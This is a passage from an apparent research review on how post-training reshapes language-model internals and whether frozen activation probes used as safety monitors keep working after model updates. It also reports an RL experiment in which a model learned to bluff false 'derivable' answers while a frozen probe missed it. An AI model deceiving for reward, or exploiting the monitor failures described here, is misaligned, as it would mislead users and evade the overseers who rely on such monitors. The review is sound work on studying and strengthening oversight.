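| Lower layers | Upper layers | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −0.12 | +0.43 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Base (first 16 in OLMo 2, first 8 in Apertus) | SFT | −0.01 | +0.59 |
| SFT (first 6 in OLMo 2, first 8 in Apertus) | Base | −0.48 | −0.50 |

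The lower layers determined the result, so SFT changed more than the last steps before the answer. Six SFT layers were enough to give the OLMo 2 base model the whole deficit, although the other 26 had never been through SFT.

Some hybrids score outside the range of the two models they combine. Apertus with 8 SFT layers scored −0.50, well below both of those models, and with a single SFT layer it scored +0.73, well above both. Stitching did not cause such effects on a control task about general facts, but the models did well on that task, and small disturbances matter more when a model is close to guessing. So stitching shows which weights are enough to carry a difference into another network, but not where the intact model computes that difference.

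The results were different on the chats, where SFT improved OLMo 2 from −0.07 to +0.38 and harmed Apertus, from −0.23 to −0.73. The early SFT layers were needed for most of this change but weren't enough to cause it. Replacing them with base layers again removed most of the effect. OLMo 2 fell to +0.10 with only the first 4 layers replaced, and Apertus returned to −0.27 with 8. Putting the first 8 SFT layers under base upper layers left both models near their base level, at −0.07 and −0.31. It took 16 SFT layers, half the network, to bring OLMo 2 to +0.27 and Apertus to −0.70.

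### Why early weights can matter at later positions

Stitching exchanges all the token positions at once, but Laubrock also used activation patching to exchange only some of them between checkpoints. The prompt had an instruction, then the text, then the question and an answer cue. At layer 16, replacing the vectors at the text's positions had almost no effect on either model, while replacing those at the question and answer cue transferred the whole difference. The OLMo 2 base model fell from −0.12 to −0.61 with the SFT model's vectors there, and the SFT model rose from −0.50 to +0.04 with the base model's.

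The responsible weights are in the early layers, but the change shows up only at positions after the text. These findings are compatible because a layer applies the same weights at every position, so new weights in layers 1 to 6 change how the network processes the question as well as the text.

Attention then turns a change at the question into a change in what the model reads from the text. At a question position, the query comes from that position's own vector, and an attention head weights each earlier position in proportion to exp(query · key). Suppose a text contains a formal word with key (1, 0) and a colloquial word with key (0, 1), and new early weights turn the query from (0, 2) into (2, 0). The base model's head puts 88% of its weight on the colloquial word, and the tuned model's head puts 88% on the formal one. The text's own vectors are identical in both. (The numbers are invented.)

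By the middle of the network, the later positions already contain most of the relevant information from the text. Replacing the text's vectors at layer 16 is too late to change this, and the difference is now in the vectors at the question and answer cue.

In a second possible route, new weights in the early layers change the text's own vectors, and later positions read the altered vectors within the first few layers. Patching at 12 depths suggests that this happened in Apertus, where the text's vectors carried roughly a quarter to a half of the difference at layers 6 to 12 and nothing from layer 14 onwards. In OLMo 2, the text's vectors carried nothing at any depth. The instruction before the text, which already mentions humans and AI, carried part of the difference in the lower layers of both models.

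Laubrock did not measure attention queries directly. In OLMo 2, restoring only the base model's MLPs in the first 16 layers brought d′ back to −0.09, while restoring only its attention blocks brought it to −0.35. This result is compatible with the query explanation, because MLPs help build the vectors that later layers use to compute their queries.

### SFT repaired judgments about negated statements

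The German texts are confidential or under copyright, so Laubrock repeated the main tests on public data. The models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 0.80, and the Apertus base model's had a d′ of −0.88, meaning it called false statements true more often than it did true ones. After SFT, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the latter being the highest value possible with this number of statements. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly, so post-training could not improve their answers.

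In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, probes trained on statements without "not" tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. The probes had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. Probes trained the same way on the SFT models ranked the negated statements correctly.

In the stitching experiments, this repair depended on deeper layers than the authorship effect did. In both models, replacing the first 8 SFT layers with base layers preserved the repair, but replacing the first 16 removed all of it. The necessary weights were therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16.

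In OLMo 2, patching by position shows that the repair moves along the prompt. The table gives the share of the repair that the base model gained when it received the SFT model's vectors at one set of positions.

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement itself | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| Everything after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

At layer 12, the statement's vectors alone were enough for most of the repair, even though every later layer still came from the base model. Those later layers could already use a correctly encoded statement, so SFT had changed their input. This prompt put the question first, so the question may have affected how the model encoded the statement. But the result was similar with the statement first, when its vectors transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12.

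The statement's vectors transferred less of the repair in the other models: at most 23% in Apertus, 19% in Gemma 3 4B and 45% in Gemma 3 12B. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onwards. Patching only at layer 20 would therefore have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that SFT did not change OLMo 2's representation of the statement.

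### Training data can set the direction of the readout

SFT helped models judge whether a statement was true but hurt their judgment of whether an AI had written a text. The training data may explain why. Laubrock searched the data used to train OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests for the first kind of judgment but none for the second.

To test the explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles. One version used correct labels and another used random ones. The table shows the d′ of each version's answers.

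| Labels | New articles from the same source | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Correct | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on everything except the chats, where accuracy fell below chance. Probes refit after training predicted authorship about as well as those fitted before it, including on the chats. The model's new answers on the chats also correlated with the output of a news-authorship probe that Laubrock had fitted on the untouched base model. The rank correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels, and it was still 0.63 after controlling for a word-frequency classifier. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to use a signal that was already in its activations but that tends to indicate the wrong author on chats.

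This is good evidence that a small amount of data can redirect the readout, at least in one model trained with LoRA. It doesn't explain the original decline, because training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it.

### A four-cell test for late layers

Stitching can also show whether a change in the late layers, such as the drift under RL, depends on changes in earlier layers to work. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this dependence in a base model and a tuned one by combining the lower layers of each with the upper layers of the other.

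Both models continue the same prompt until they first disagree about the next token. At that point, Zhou runs all four combinations of early and late layers and records

Y(early, late) = logit of the tuned model's token − logit of the base model's token

Swapping in the tuned late layers then has one effect after the base model's early layers and another after the tuned model's:

Δ_base = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

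Δ_tuned = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base

If C is close to zero, the late change works about equally well in both settings. If C is positive, the late change works better after the early layers that went through the same training. The table shows two contrasting results, with the late layers starting about 60% of the way through the network.

| Models | Δ_base | Δ_tuned | C |
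|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | +3.430 | +3.275 | −0.154 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.759 | +2.439 | +1.680 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained by SFT on mathematics. Its late layers had their full effect even on activations from a model without that training. The late layers of the instruction-tuned models kept less than a third of their effect when they followed the base model's early layers instead of their own. They still changed the top-ranked token almost as often (49% of cases, compared with 53%), but often to a token other than the tuned model's, which became the top choice in only 22% of cases, compared with 51%.

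The difference C is symmetric, because its four terms can be rearranged to show that it also measures how much more the tuned early layers help when tuned late layers follow them. A positive C means that the two tuned halves work better together, but it doesn't show which half adapted to the other.

The same arithmetic helps interpret Laubrock's Apertus hybrids, with d′ in place of logits. The SFT upper layers raised d′ by 0.16 when they followed base lower layers and by 0.46 when they followed SFT lower layers. Since both effects were positive, the lower layers account for the whole decline on the textbook summaries, and the upper layers offset part of it.

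Zhou also compared seven tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts. OpenMath2 and DeepSeek's distilled Llama were both trained with SFT, but C was −0.54 for OpenMath2 and +1.39 for the distilled Llama. In the Tulu 3 series, C rose from +0.46 after SFT to +1.73 after DPO and +2.20 in the final model. Preference optimization and RL may have made the two halves depend more on each other. But each checkpoint first diverges from the base model at different tokens, and C can also grow just because a model has moved further from its base. Dividing C by the total change in logits would help separate these explanations.

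Across the five instruction-tuned models, C was positive wherever Zhou divided the network into early and late layers, from 40% depth to the final layer. It peaked at about 1.8 with the boundary at 50% depth and fell to 0.34 when only the final layer counted as late.

### The same responses can need different early layers

These released models differ in too many ways to show what controls C, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment. Zhou trained two LoRA versions of the same base model to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, or with the answer reversed. One version received ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON. The other received made-up codes, such as "::DAX::", each standing for one format. The problems, target responses, number of updates and training method were the same for both.

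Both versions learned the task almost perfectly, but C was higher with the codes in all six pairs of runs. The average difference was 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

A plausible reason is that the base model's early layers already encode a request for JSON, which new late layers can act on, but encode no meaning for "::DAX::". If the tuned early layers learn to translate the code into a format, late layers that depend on this translation won't work without it. The late layers could instead have learned to interpret the code themselves.

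The absolute values are harder to interpret. In Llama, C was negative in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes. C can be negative when either tuned half is enough by itself. To use invented numbers, if Y is −2 for the base model, +5 for both hybrids and +6 for the tuned model, then Δ_base is 7, Δ_tuned is 1 and C is −6. The size of the effect in Qwen also depends on the measure. Scoring only the target token, without subtracting a competing token's score, reduced the difference to 2.15, with the lower bound of the confidence interval barely above zero.

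Even so, the experiment shows that SFT on identical responses can distribute computation across layers differently depending on how those responses are requested. Two models that behave the same way after training with the same method may therefore require different computation in their early layers.

### A backtracking signal that only the reasoning model uses

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider, typically with the word "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for the origin of this backtracking in the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They took reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 and had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtrack. They ran the transcripts through the base model and computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 10, using a five-token window that starts 12 tokens before each backtracking sentence.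 The vector therefore reflects what the base model represents shortly before the backtracking begins.

Adding this vector to DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama made it produce "Wait" and "But" far more often, but adding it to the base model did not cause backtracking. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the base model's vector and had the same effects. So a usable direction was present at layer 10 before post-training, and post-training seems to have changed how the later layers respond to it.

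The logit lens did not connect the vector with "Wait", so the vector doesn't just make particular words more likely. Ward and colleagues tested whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. Random noise also caused a little backtracking in the distilled model, though much less than the vector did.

The vector might have no visible effect on the base model simply because that model rarely writes "Wait" to begin with. Suppose the vector multiplies the odds of "Wait" by 20 in both models. A probability of 1% would rise to 17%, which is easy to notice, while a probability of 0.001% would rise to only 0.02%. Comparing the change in the log-odds of "Wait" in both models on the same transcripts would show whether their later layers respond differently.

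Ward and colleagues describe backtracking as a product of RL, but the model they steered was distilled, so their result is about SFT. Their result also contrasts with the emergent misalignment experiments by Kassem and colleagues, where the later layers could already respond to the direction before fine-tuning.

### Arithmetic: stable probes, better written reasoning

Addition is useful for this question because researchers know every intermediate value. Each column has an incoming carry, and its outgoing carry is

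carry out = 1 if (digit + digit + carry in) ≥ 10, otherwise 0

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes for these carries at all 32 layers of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, both after SFT and after the later DPO and RLVR stages. The table shows the probes' accuracy, averaged over layers.

| What the probe predicts, and where | Always guessing the commoner value | SFT | After RLVR |
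|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry, end of prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Outgoing carry, end of prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Incoming carry, two-thirds through the reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |

Probe accuracy hardly differed between the two checkpoints and was fairly flat across layers, so there is no sign that DPO and RLVR moved information about the carries to different layers. The lack of change partway through the reasoning is weak evidence, because the probes there barely beat guessing.

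Dalton then tried to change the carries. Dalton first moved the activation at a single token and layer along the probe's direction, to the value typical of the opposite carry. Compared with moving it along random directions, this shifted the model's preference for the answer that the opposite carry would give by 0.004 nats after SFT and −0.002 after RLVR, both indistinguishable from zero. Swapping a learned subspace containing about half of the 4,096 dimensions produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases after SFT and 8 of 64 after RLVR. Replacing whole activations at eight tokens never produced the predicted answer.

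The models may still use carries despite these failures, since they may spread them over more tokens or layers than Dalton changed, or recompute them. But without a working intervention, the stable probes can't show whether RLVR changed how later layers use the carry.

The written reasoning did change. In one experiment, accuracy depended more on which model had written the reasoning than on which model finished it. The SFT and RLVR models each finished both models' reasoning for 100 problems. With the SFT model's reasoning, the SFT model got 89 right and the RLVR model got 91. With the RLVR model's reasoning, the SFT model got 96 right and the RLVR model got 95.

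A simple explanation is that the RLVR model makes fewer mistakes in its written solutions. Its original solutions were correct on 97 of these problems and the SFT model's on 90, close to the scores both readers achieved. The problems were also easy, and the models got 99 and 98 right with no written reasoning. Still, the experiment raises the possibility that post-training can leave the carry equally readable inside the model but change the text the model writes for itself to read later. Probes at a fixed position would miss that change.

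### Falling accuracy during RL

Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a simpler kind of information through post-training. Each prompt lists several names, each with a task, followed by distracting words and a question about one of the names. They compared the model's answers with the predictions of a probe refit at every checkpoint.

In OLMo 2 7B, SFT cut the number of wrong answers from 194 to 58 out of 400, and DPO and RLVR then reduced it only to 48. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. SFT therefore made the information easier for the probe to read, so the improvement in answers wasn't purely a change in how later layers use that information.

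The result was different for an Olmo 3 base model trained by RL without SFT. Over 2,400 steps of GRPO on coding tasks, its accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the refit probe showed no trend. RL seems to have left the information in place here but made the model worse at using it.

The evidence for that is thin. With 300 prompts per checkpoint, the fall in accuracy is about two standard errors. With only five checkpoints, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the probe's accuracy moves in the same direction every time. In a second analysis of GRPO on a coding reward, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a refit probe's score did decline, from 0.864 to 0.792, nearly as much as the model's own accuracy, which fell by 0.08. If both analyses describe the same process, the answers may have got worse mainly because the information became harder to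 read, with little change in how the later layers used it.

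## Does a probe trained before post-training still work at its old layer?

Developers would like to reuse a probe trained on a base model, unchanged, on every model trained from that base. At the same layer, these frozen probes often still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the right threshold for flagging a prompt is much less stable than this ranking.

### Distillation and instruction tuning left the ranking intact

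Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged, at the same layer, to both DeepSeek's distilled reasoning version of that model and the developer's own instruction-tuned version. For training data, Tsatsos used the 450 prompts of XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Each probe read the average activation over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data, and chose the layer using the base model alone.

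The table shows AUCs for the frozen probes and for probes refit on each successor. The angle measures how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned.

| Base model | Base AUC | Distilled: frozen, refit | Angle | Instruction-tuned: frozen, refit | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 0.881 | 35° | 0.872, 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 0.930 | 35° | 0.925, 0.948 | 24° |
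| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 0.923 | 31° | 0.926, 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 0.958 | 31° | 0.938, 0.948 | 17° |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Refitting the probe would have raised its AUC by 0.006 to 0.033.

Tsatsos repeated the test at every layer with a simpler probe, the difference of class means. The largest loss was 0.030, at layer 24 of the distilled Llama, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result. Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction about as much as it rotated 38 other directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How".

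The study provides very little evidence about RL. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried public checkpoints trained from base models by RL alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. RL had changed the activations so little that almost any probe would still have worked.

### Why a 30-degree rotation can cost so little

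Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of activations, with equal noise in every direction and centres d′ standard deviations apart. If the line between the centres turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a frozen probe along the old line sees

separation = d′ · cos θ

AUC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A rotation of 30 degrees cuts a separation of 3.0 to 2.6, and the AUC falls from about 0.983 to 0.967. At 60 degrees the separation would be 1.5 and the AUC about 0.856. Small rotations are cheap because the cosine falls slowly at first, and because an AUC near 1 hardly responds to modest losses of separation.

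A rotation can also leave the frozen probe's performance unchanged. Suppose the line between the centres is (3, 0) in the base model, and training adds a second component without changing the first, giving (3, 1.73). The direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the frozen probe still measures a separation of 3.0. A refit probe would do better, with a separation of 3.46 and an AUC of 0.993.

The results for the distilled models look like a mixture of these two cases. Under pure rotation, a frozen probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation that a refit probe finds, but the frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. In all eight successors, a refit probe also scored higher than the original probe did on the base model. But there are only four distilled models, all from one recipe, and in the instruction-tuned models the frozen probes kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others. A refit probe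 trained on 450 prompts also gives an imperfect estimate of the best possible separation.

### How much comes from the words alone

Every model in the comparison receives the same prompts, so a probe that mostly detects alarming words would keep working after almost any post-training. Its continued success would provide little evidence about the features behind the model's decisions.

To check for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the base models' probes. The gap was smaller on OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.640 there and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, and for Llama the two confidence intervals overlapped. The frozen probes still transferred on OR-Bench, with changes of −0.015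 to +0.053, but in Llama they captured little information beyond the wording of the prompts.

### A benchmark in which many probes failed

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reached a much less reassuring result. Duan trained linear probes on two already instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze the probes, and then applied 12 kinds of update to the models. Some were quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and the rest were LoRA fine-tuning. With four monitoring tasks, six layers and five probes per setting, this gave 2,520 usable test cells.

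Quantization was nearly harmless, lowering AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cells. LoRA fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% of cells, whether Duan merged the adapter into the weights or kept it separate. QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, did so in 54%.

The results also differed greatly by task. The table covers all the updates together.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Drops of 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
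|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations (synthetic) | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Depth made less difference. The six layers ranged from 4 to 24, covering most of both networks. Quantization had almost no effect at any layer, LoRA fine-tuning harmed probes at most layers, and QLoRA did the most harm at the middle layers. Duan refit probes at their original layers in 42 of the cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was still at the old layer, but in a form the old probe could no longer decode well.

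The number of cells makes the benchmark look larger than it is. The five probes in each setting were trained on overlapping data, and the merged adapters give almost exactly the same results as the separate ones. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four for each model.

### Why the two studies disagree

Duan found larger losses than Tsatsos, even though adding a LoRA adapter to a finished chat model is a lighter intervention than turning a base model into a reasoning model. The choice of task explains much of this difference. On XSTest, the only dataset that both studies used for training, Duan's probes were stable too. A third of the cells in each row of the table are for quantization, which rarely caused drops. Without those cells, Duan's counts imply large drops in 82% to 86% of the cells for personal information, but only 8% to 12% for XSTest.

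Part of that contrast comes from measuring losses in AUC. Under the equal-noise model, a pure rotation would have to reach about 50 degrees to lower the typical XSTest probe's AUC by 0.05 from its starting value of 0.993, but only 36 degrees to lower the weaker personal-information probe's AUC by the same amount. Some of Duan's adapters were also trained to rewrite text containing personal information, which may have changed the features that the personal-information probe uses.

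The token position probably matters as well. Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, where the model prepares the first word of its reply, and fine-tuning on new replies may change that position more than others. Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens of plain text. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. Their probes normally averaged over the tokens of the user's message, and on OLMo 2's SFT step the AUC rose by 0.003. When they read only the last position of the formatted prompt, the AUC changed by up to −0.048. They also selected a new layer and probe setting for that test, so it isn't a clean comparison.

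Shire and Kim also found that choosing a probe's layer well can limit how much its performance drops. In 18 comparisons between successive public models, the AUC at the layer chosen beforehand never changed by more than 0.006. At other layers it fell by as much as 0.106, or 0.157 with weaker regularization, which lets a probe fit its training data more closely. Duan's figures weight six fixed layers equally, while Tsatsos's headline figures use each probe's best layer.

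Regularization could matter because a closely fitted probe may depend on exact cancellation. In the earlier example of an activation (c + n, n), the best probe subtracts the second number from the first to remove the noise n. If fine-tuning shrinks the second number to 0.8n, a fifth of the noise returns. A difference-of-means probe doesn't rely on this cancellation, so the change should harm it less. This may be why Tsatsos's layer-by-layer check, which used such a probe, found no large drops at any layer.

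### Repairing a probe without new labels

If the information is still there in a different form, a developer may be able to translate it back. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a matrix A at each layer so that

A · h_new ≈ h_old

The old probe then reads A · h_new instead of h_new. The developer needs no labels, only activations from both models.

Duan tested this repair on 216 cells. It succeeded in all 111 that had degraded enough to need it. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as success, which is a lenient standard, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information had an AUC of 0.855 before the update, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after the repair. Matching each prompt's new activation with a different prompt's old one made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on the correct pairing.

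Because the matrix works within a single layer, it could not have restored a feature that was no longer linearly readable there. Its success is further evidence that these updates changed how the layer represents the information without removing it.

### The alarm can fail while the ranking survives

AUC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs a threshold. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. The AUC is 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 37% of harmful ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags 9% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. If the update instead subtracted 1, the monitor would flag only 9% of harmful prompts.

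Shire and Kim found both kinds of failure in real models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the frozen probe and threshold to the updated model. The flagged share at least doubled in 10 of their 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

In the most extreme case, from Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by just 0.0058. After the next update of the instruction-tuned model, the probe instead missed more harmful prompts. The share it caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 cases would have counted as a failure under the AUC criteria in Duan's benchmark.

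Changing layers would not reliably have avoided the problem. Shire and Kim tested every second layer in nine of the comparisons, and in each one the probe on at least one layer flagged more than three times as many harmless prompts as before. Eight of the 10 large increases came from comparisons in which both models read plain text, without the chat format that the instruction-tuned models normally use, which may have exaggerated the shift.

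Tsatsos saw signs of the same problem. At the default threshold, the base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in OR-Bench on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Even within one model, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

The shift can be large even if training moves activations almost at right angles to the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on general instructions and on safety data. After 25 steps, the safety data had moved the average harmless prompt by 51 units with a cosine of 0.041 to the probe's direction, or about 2.1 units (51 × 0.041) towards "harmful". General instructions had moved it by 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, so hardly at all along the probe's direction. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times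 its target after the safety data and 1.6 times after the general instructions. Safety training may therefore be especially likely to disrupt a safety monitor's threshold, though each result comes from a single training run.

Resetting the threshold is easy. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from their scores, which brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. The new threshold didn't always restore detection. In the Mistral base-to-instruct case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

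Realigning the activations was less reliable for this purpose. One type of map left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine of the same comparisons, and a map restricted to rotations and reflections did so in six.

### SFT moved the threshold more than DPO or RL did

Two model families in the study have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and the last stage in both is RLVR. In each row of the table, the probe and threshold come from the earlier checkpoint.

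| Training stage | False-positive rate, relative to before | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.87 | 0.973, 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 0.986, 0.986 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO to final | 1.06 | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 0.987, 0.986 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO to final | 0.91 | 0.987, 0.987 |

Only the SFT step moved the threshold by much. Heidari and colleagues found a similar pattern for evaluation awareness in Olmo 3, where nearly all of the rotation came from SFT. But Shire and Kim gave the base model plain text and the SFT model a chat template, so the new format could account for some or all of the threshold shift. When they probed the last token position instead, the SFT step no longer doubled the false-positive rate.

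Two anonymous submissions from October 2026 report similar results. *The Base Case* tests safety probes on OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. It reports that the probes' rankings survive post-training but the threshold for 5% false positives shifts. Further updates to a post-trained model move that threshold less than updates to the base model do. *Fighting the Drift* follows frozen probes through SFT, preference optimization and RL in OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and finds that most of the gap between frozen and refit probes appears after SFT. SFT also came first in all of these model families, so RL applied directly to a base model might disrupt probes more.

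### A large rotation after GRPO

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B base model with a public version trained by GRPO on school mathematics, using probes that separated mathematics problems from factual questions. The average cosine similarity between the two models' directions was 0.453 for the difference of means and 0.445 for the probe weights, a rotation of about 63 degrees. The similarity was high in the earliest layers, fell to about 0.17 near layer 15, and partly recovered in later layers. A refit probe still reached an AUC of 1.00.

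This is far more change than Tsatsos saw in checkpoints trained by RL alone, and GRPO may not have caused all of it. Nabi did not train the GRPO checkpoint, and compared it with a custom implementation of the base model. Any difference in starting weights, earlier training or implementation would add to the measured rotation. The differences of means also came from raw activations, and Tsatsos found that cosines computed this way are unstable because a few very large values dominate them. In one pair of models, they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out.

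The perfect score after training is also less impressive because a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.991. Nabi's main results compare directions and refit probes, which can't show whether the base model's probe would still work on the GRPO model.

### A frozen probe on a model that learned to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) applied frozen probes after RL runs that drastically changed the model's behaviour. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. The model could answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. Claiming "derivable" without a valid proof received a reward of b, and an "underivable" answer whose list passed a check received r. They varied the ratio of r to b across runs.

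On an underivable puzzle, an honest attempt earns an average reward of pr, where p is the probability that the model's list passes, and a bluff always earns b. When pr/b was well below 1, GRPO trained the model to call every puzzle derivable.

Before RL, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe for the correct answer at the last token of the prompt. They chose layer 27, where the probe was 99% accurate. The table shows four of the runs, using the value of p from before training.

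| pr/b | Underivable puzzles answered honestly | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUC | Refit probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 50.8% | 0.916 | 97.5% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 64.2% | 0.976 | 97.5% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 95.0% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 99.2% | 1.000 | 99.6% |

In the first run, the frozen probe's accuracy was no better than chance, although its AUC was still above 0.9. A positive score meant "derivable". Underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18 in the runs that ended honest, but between +2 and +13 in the ten runs on these puzzles that collapsed into bluffing. In those ten runs, derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27. The scores of the two groups were still separated, but the old cutoff now classified most or nearly all of the puzzles as derivable.

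With the old cutoff, the probe's output would have matched most of the model's false answers just as the model began to give them, which is when a developer most needs the monitor to work. One possible reason is that the probe had partly learned to detect the answer the model was about to give. Before RL, the model's answers were nearly always correct, so it was hard to train a probe to distinguish the truth from the model's intended answer. After the collapse, the intended answer was always "derivable", which would raise every score by a similar amount.

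Because the reward differed, the same algorithm, model and puzzles produced both the honest and the bluffing runs. Knowing that a developer used GRPO therefore isn't enough to predict whether a frozen probe will still work.

The best layer for a frozen probe also shifted slightly in these runs. In all ten collapsed runs, the probe fitted at layer 25 of the original model ranked the puzzles better than the one fitted at layer 27. In the run with a ratio of 0.40, the layer 25 probe had an AUC of 0.990, compared with 0.916 for the layer 27 probe. For a harder set of puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov had chosen layer 29, but the best frozen probe in the six collapsed runs came from layer 27 or 28.

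The refit probe at layer 27 was still 97.5% accurate in that run, so the information was still there, and the result doesn't mean that the feature moved two layers earlier. RL may have disturbed the later layers more because they are closer to the output, where the model prepares its answer. Bottman and Oblomkov also chose the original layers by accuracy on the base model, where neighbouring layers can be almost tied. On the harder puzzles, the best layer was 29 in one copy of the base model (90.4% accuracy) and 28 in a second copy (90.8%).

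## Where should monitors and interventions be placed?

After post-training, a developer can leave a model's monitors and steering vectors at their old layers or search for better layers. Most published monitors use a layer that their developers chose once, for one version of one model. Repeating the search takes little effort for a monitor and much more for steering. In several studies, the token position or the threshold mattered more than small changes in layer.

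### How published monitors choose their layers

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They compared layers by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a probe on four-fifths of the training data and testing it on the rest, and chose layer 31 of 80. When they repeated the comparison, accuracy peaked at layer 30 and declined slowly after that, so the exact choice hardly mattered. But they compared layers only on synthetic conversations, and the best layer for real ones could be different.

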